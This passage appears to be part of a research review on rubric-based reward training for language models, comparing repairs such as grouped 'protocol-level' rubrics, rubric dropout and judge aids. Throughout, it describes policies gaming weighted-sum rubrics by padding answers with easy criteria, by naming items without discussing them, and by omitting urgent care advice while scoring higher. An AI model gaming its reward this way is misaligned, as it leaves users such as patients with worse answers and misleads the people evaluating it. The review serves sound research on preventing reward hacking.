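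*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shortens rubrics for comparing AI systems by repeatedly adding the criterion that contributes the most information at levels of quality that the criteria already chosen measure poorly. On one set of financial tasks, this method needed 49 criteria to rank 15 systems with a correlation of 0.95 to a reference ranking from separate criteria, while random selection needed 131. However, a simpler model that gives every criterion the same discrimination fitted five of the six datasets better by the usual statistical standards. With so few systems, the data support choosing criteria by difficulty more than by discrimination.

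A separate filter looks for criteria that judges can apply consistently. At least three judges grade the same answers, and each criterion receives the score

$$\hat q=\frac{1+n_{\text{agree}}}{2+n_{\text{total}}}$$

where $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of answers and $n_{\text{agree}}$ the number on which all judges agree. If the judges agree on 9 of 10 answers, the score is 0.83, and the criterion passes the strictest threshold of 0.80. If they agree on 8, the score is 0.75 and the criterion goes. On a set of legal tasks, this filter raised agreement with human labels from a kappa of 0.60 to 0.74.

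The filter takes the hardest criteria out of the comparison, so the rise doesn't mean that any verdict became more accurate. On the financial tasks, the strictest threshold discarded more than half of the criteria. On the legal tasks, the score correlated only weakly with human agreement (0.13), as one would expect if judges make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues tested both steps only for evaluation and did not train a policy.

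Schmidt and colleagues use item response theory to make scores comparable between queries. A language model can rank the documents found for one query in fine detail, but its scores for different queries aren't on the same scale. The five shared criteria provide a common one. For each query, the method multiplies the ranking scores by one number and adds another, choosing both to fit the verdicts on the criteria. This raised the correlation between a query's average document score and its average human grade from 0.54 to 0.80. The human annotators didn't see the scores when grading, but the questions they answered resembled the criteria.

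The paper suggests using the calibrated scores as rewards. With GRPO, the adjustment itself would have no effect, because subtracting the group's mean removes the added number and dividing by its standard deviation removes the multiplier. The final scores also pass through a curve, which would change the gaps between answers but not their order. The method might be more useful for monitoring which prompts a policy handles badly. However, it would need the same criteria on every prompt, and most training rubrics are specific to one prompt.

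### When easy criteria outweigh a critical one

Even with sound criteria and a careful judge, a weighted sum lets minor points make up for a serious failure. Suppose a fuller headache rubric has the weights below. The short answer covers the essentials. The long answer mentions blurred vision but doesn't tell the patient to seek care, and it adds tips on rest, water, lighting and keeping a headache diary.

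| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to seek same-day care for warning symptoms | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Names blurred vision as a warning symptom | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Advises against ibuprofen | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Names paracetamol as the alternative | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Four self-care tips | 0.3 each | none | all four |
| **Weighted sum** | | 0.74 | 0.78 |
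| **Grouped criteria** | | 0.74 | 0.63 |

Under the weighted sum, the four tips are worth 1.2 points, more than the 1.0 lost by leaving out the urgent advice. The last row uses the remedy that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes, called protocol-level rubrics. It sorts the criteria into a few groups that follow the stages of a clinical decision, and a group counts only if every criterion in it holds:

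$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in I_k}c_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

$I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $W_k$ is their total weight, and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if not. In the example, the first two criteria form a group on warning symptoms, the next two form a group on medicines, and the tips form a third group. The long answer now gets no points for naming blurred vision, because it fails the rest of that criterion's group.

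Once, before training, a model sorts 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as one description. Each description ends with a condition that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care. The judge then gives one verdict per group.

The study first tested the incentive without training any model, by editing answers to 300 clinical questions. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. When the same criteria were grouped, naming an item no longer raised the reward.

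It then trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics from RubricHub, with a ByteDance model as the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the results for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each prompt. Appropriateness is the score on a smaller set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The figures are averages over three training runs.

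| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted three times as heavily | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating with the whole rubric in view | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 |

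Grouping the criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss in appropriateness, so the weighted sum caused part of that loss. Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar decline to what their rubrics left out. Both explanations can be right, since more than half of the loss remained under every method of combining verdicts. The repaired policy's answers were still more than three times as long as the original model's. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the repaired policy to the untrained model in about two-thirds of the pairs it decided, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%.

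The single overall rating did as well as protocol-level rubrics in medicine and needs no rewriting. Gunjal and colleagues also found this method, which they call implicit aggregation, slightly better. In science it recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for protocol-level rubrics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote the groups and judged the results, but appropriateness changed by less than two points when another model wrote the groups.

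Qian and colleagues found that changing how they combined verdicts altered accuracy by less than two points, which seems to contradict these findings. But all of their alternatives were weighted averages, and they graded existing answers, so no policy had yet learned to exploit the points that were easy to earn.

Even with grouping, a high score in one group can make up for a low score in another. If the self-care tips in the example were worth 1.8 points instead of 1.2, the long answer would again score highest.

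A simpler method, fine-tuning the model to imitate answers released with RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score, raised appropriateness to 66.3, higher than any of these rewards did. But it lowered the larger Qwen3-8B's score on GPQA-Diamond by 12 points.

### Changing the rubric during training

A model gains the most reward from a loophole that works at every training step. *Rubric Dropout*, by Yang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind RubricArmor), removes a random share of each rubric's criteria, redrawn at every step, and always keeps at least three. It scores all 16 answers to a prompt with the same reduced rubric so that their rewards remain comparable.

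On average, dropout leaves the direction of the reward unchanged and only adds noise. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the variance it adds to answer $i$'s credit is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

where $f$ is the share of criteria removed, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $\delta_{k,i}$ is the difference between the answer's verdict on that criterion and the group average. The noise is greatest when an answer owes its lead to one heavy criterion and smaller when the lead is spread over many. The paper offers this as an intuition about why dropout might discourage narrow tricks and doesn't claim to have proved it.

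GPT-4o-mini again gave the training rewards. The table shows average scores given by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, on questions from other sources. The averages cover steps 400 to 600, after quality had begun to fall.

| Policy and field | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
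| 4 billion parameters, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion parameters, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped in nearly every case and needed no extra calls to the judge. It hardly changed training rewards on the full rubric. In medicine, dropping half the criteria for the largest policy model also reduced the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected, from 40.4% to 37.2%.

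Some of these gains may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues trained most configurations once, but trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout twice. One run averaged 26.2, and the other averaged 23.1, which is no better than training without dropout. The largest policy's 7-point gain in science is more convincing.

Dropout also slowed the decline without preventing it. After its peak in science, the largest policy lost 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 when dropout removed half the criteria. Its best checkpoint without dropout scored 10 points higher than the dropout run's later average. Stopping near the peak would therefore have helped more than dropout, if the developer could find the peak. Finding it with a stronger judge is expensive, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

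Many rubrics state the same requirement twice. If ordinary dropout removes each copy half the time, it removes both only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, at least one copy still rewards the same behaviour. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across all six combinations of field and policy size. The 2.8-point gain comes from one of two pairs of runs for the same medical policy. In the other pair, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

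Yang and colleagues also tested the opposite approach, giving more weight to criteria whose verdicts vary most within a group of answers. This resembles weighting by information, because a yes/no verdict varies most when half the answers pass. In medicine, the stronger judge's score averaged 27.0, below the 28.2 for ordinary training. This was one run with a modified version of the reweighting method, but it suggests that criteria that separate answers well aren't necessarily good ones to train on, since a criterion that the policy is learning to exploit also separates answers.

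Dropout can't add missing criteria to a rubric. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei et al., 2025) adds them during training by comparing the current policy's answers with reference answers. If the policy had begun to invent maximum doses for paracetamol, the comparison could reveal this and lead to a criterion against it. RubricArmor relies on guesses about which faults a policy will develop, whereas this method responds to faults that have already appeared. EvoRubrics also updates its rubrics as the policy changes.

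### Helping the judge

The most direct repair for judge error is a better judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, a better judge prevented most of the undeserved credit but not the decline measured by judges without a rubric.

A better rubric can also make the judge's work easier. RubricArmor tells its repair model to state the facts needed for each verdict, so that the judge doesn't have to know them. The same repaired rubrics improved accuracy for all five other judges tested. With them, the weak GPT-4o-mini scored 71.5% on JudgeBench, close to the 73.2% scored by the much newer Gemini 3.5 Flash with unrepaired rubrics. Gemini reached 79.9% with the repaired rubrics, so they help a strong judge too, at least on existing answers.

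Qian and colleagues tried showing the judge the headings above each criterion in the rubric's tree. For example, a criterion about blurred vision might appear under "safety" and then "warning symptoms". They edited answers to violate particular criteria and asked judges to identify exactly those criteria. When an edit violated one criterion, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 30.8% of the time with the headings and 26.8% without them.

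The paper attributes such gains to the meaning of the headings, but their meaning explains at most part of the benefit. When Qian and colleagues substituted headings that didn't fit, DeepSeek's accuracy on these edits fell by 0.1 points in one sample and rose by 0.3 in another. In the other tests, these headings lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.0 points.

Another repair is to let the judge refuse to follow a bad rubric, as C2 does. This could limit the damage from false or irrelevant criteria, but only if the judge can detect that the rubric is wrong. If the headache rubric required the answer to recommend aspirin, a medically competent judge could reject it, but a judge that shared the generator's mistake would not.

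### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | Main error it addresses | Who measured the trained policy | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack and repair | Rubric error | A related judge, with physicians' rubrics | Up to seven rounds of several model calls per prompt |
| Meaning check and sample answers | Both | The training judge, with physicians' rubrics | Six sample answers per prompt and 12 verdicts per candidate criterion |
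| Agreement filter | Judge error | Nobody | At least three judges, once |
| Grouped criteria | Rubric error, in how criteria combine | A different judge, with physicians' criteria | At least one model call per prompt |
| Random dropout | Exploitation of either error | A different judge, with different rubrics | None |
| Stronger judge | Judge error | A panel of three models, with and without rubrics | A higher price for every verdict in training |

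None of these repairs needs new human labels, although people supplied many of the labels and criteria used to test them. Most of the work happens before training, so it grows with the number of prompts. A stronger judge and the filter in RAR², which needs five verdicts per criterion, both require more computation at every step. The filter is the only repair here that experts favoured in a blind comparison, but experts had also written its rubrics, so nobody has shown the same benefit with machine-written ones.

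Grouping is the best-supported repair for compensation, because its test changed only how verdicts were combined, used a separate judge and repeated the training three times. Dropout was also tested with a separate judge, but with less repetition. RubricArmor does the most to find missing criteria, which grouping and dropout cannot find, but its training runs were short. The signals that Aich and colleagues developed from RIFT could help decide which rubrics need such resource-intensive treatment, though nobody has tested those signals in training.

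Researchers have mostly combined repairs within a single method, for example by pairing grouping with conditions that void a group. Neither the RubricArmor study nor the Rubric Dropout study trained a policy with both methods, although the methods work at different stages and should be compatible. Dropout is harder to combine with grouping because protocol-level rubrics have only two to five groups. Dropout always keeps at least three items, so it could remove at most two groups and often none. Lowering that minimum would leave some updates with no reward for advice about warning symptoms.
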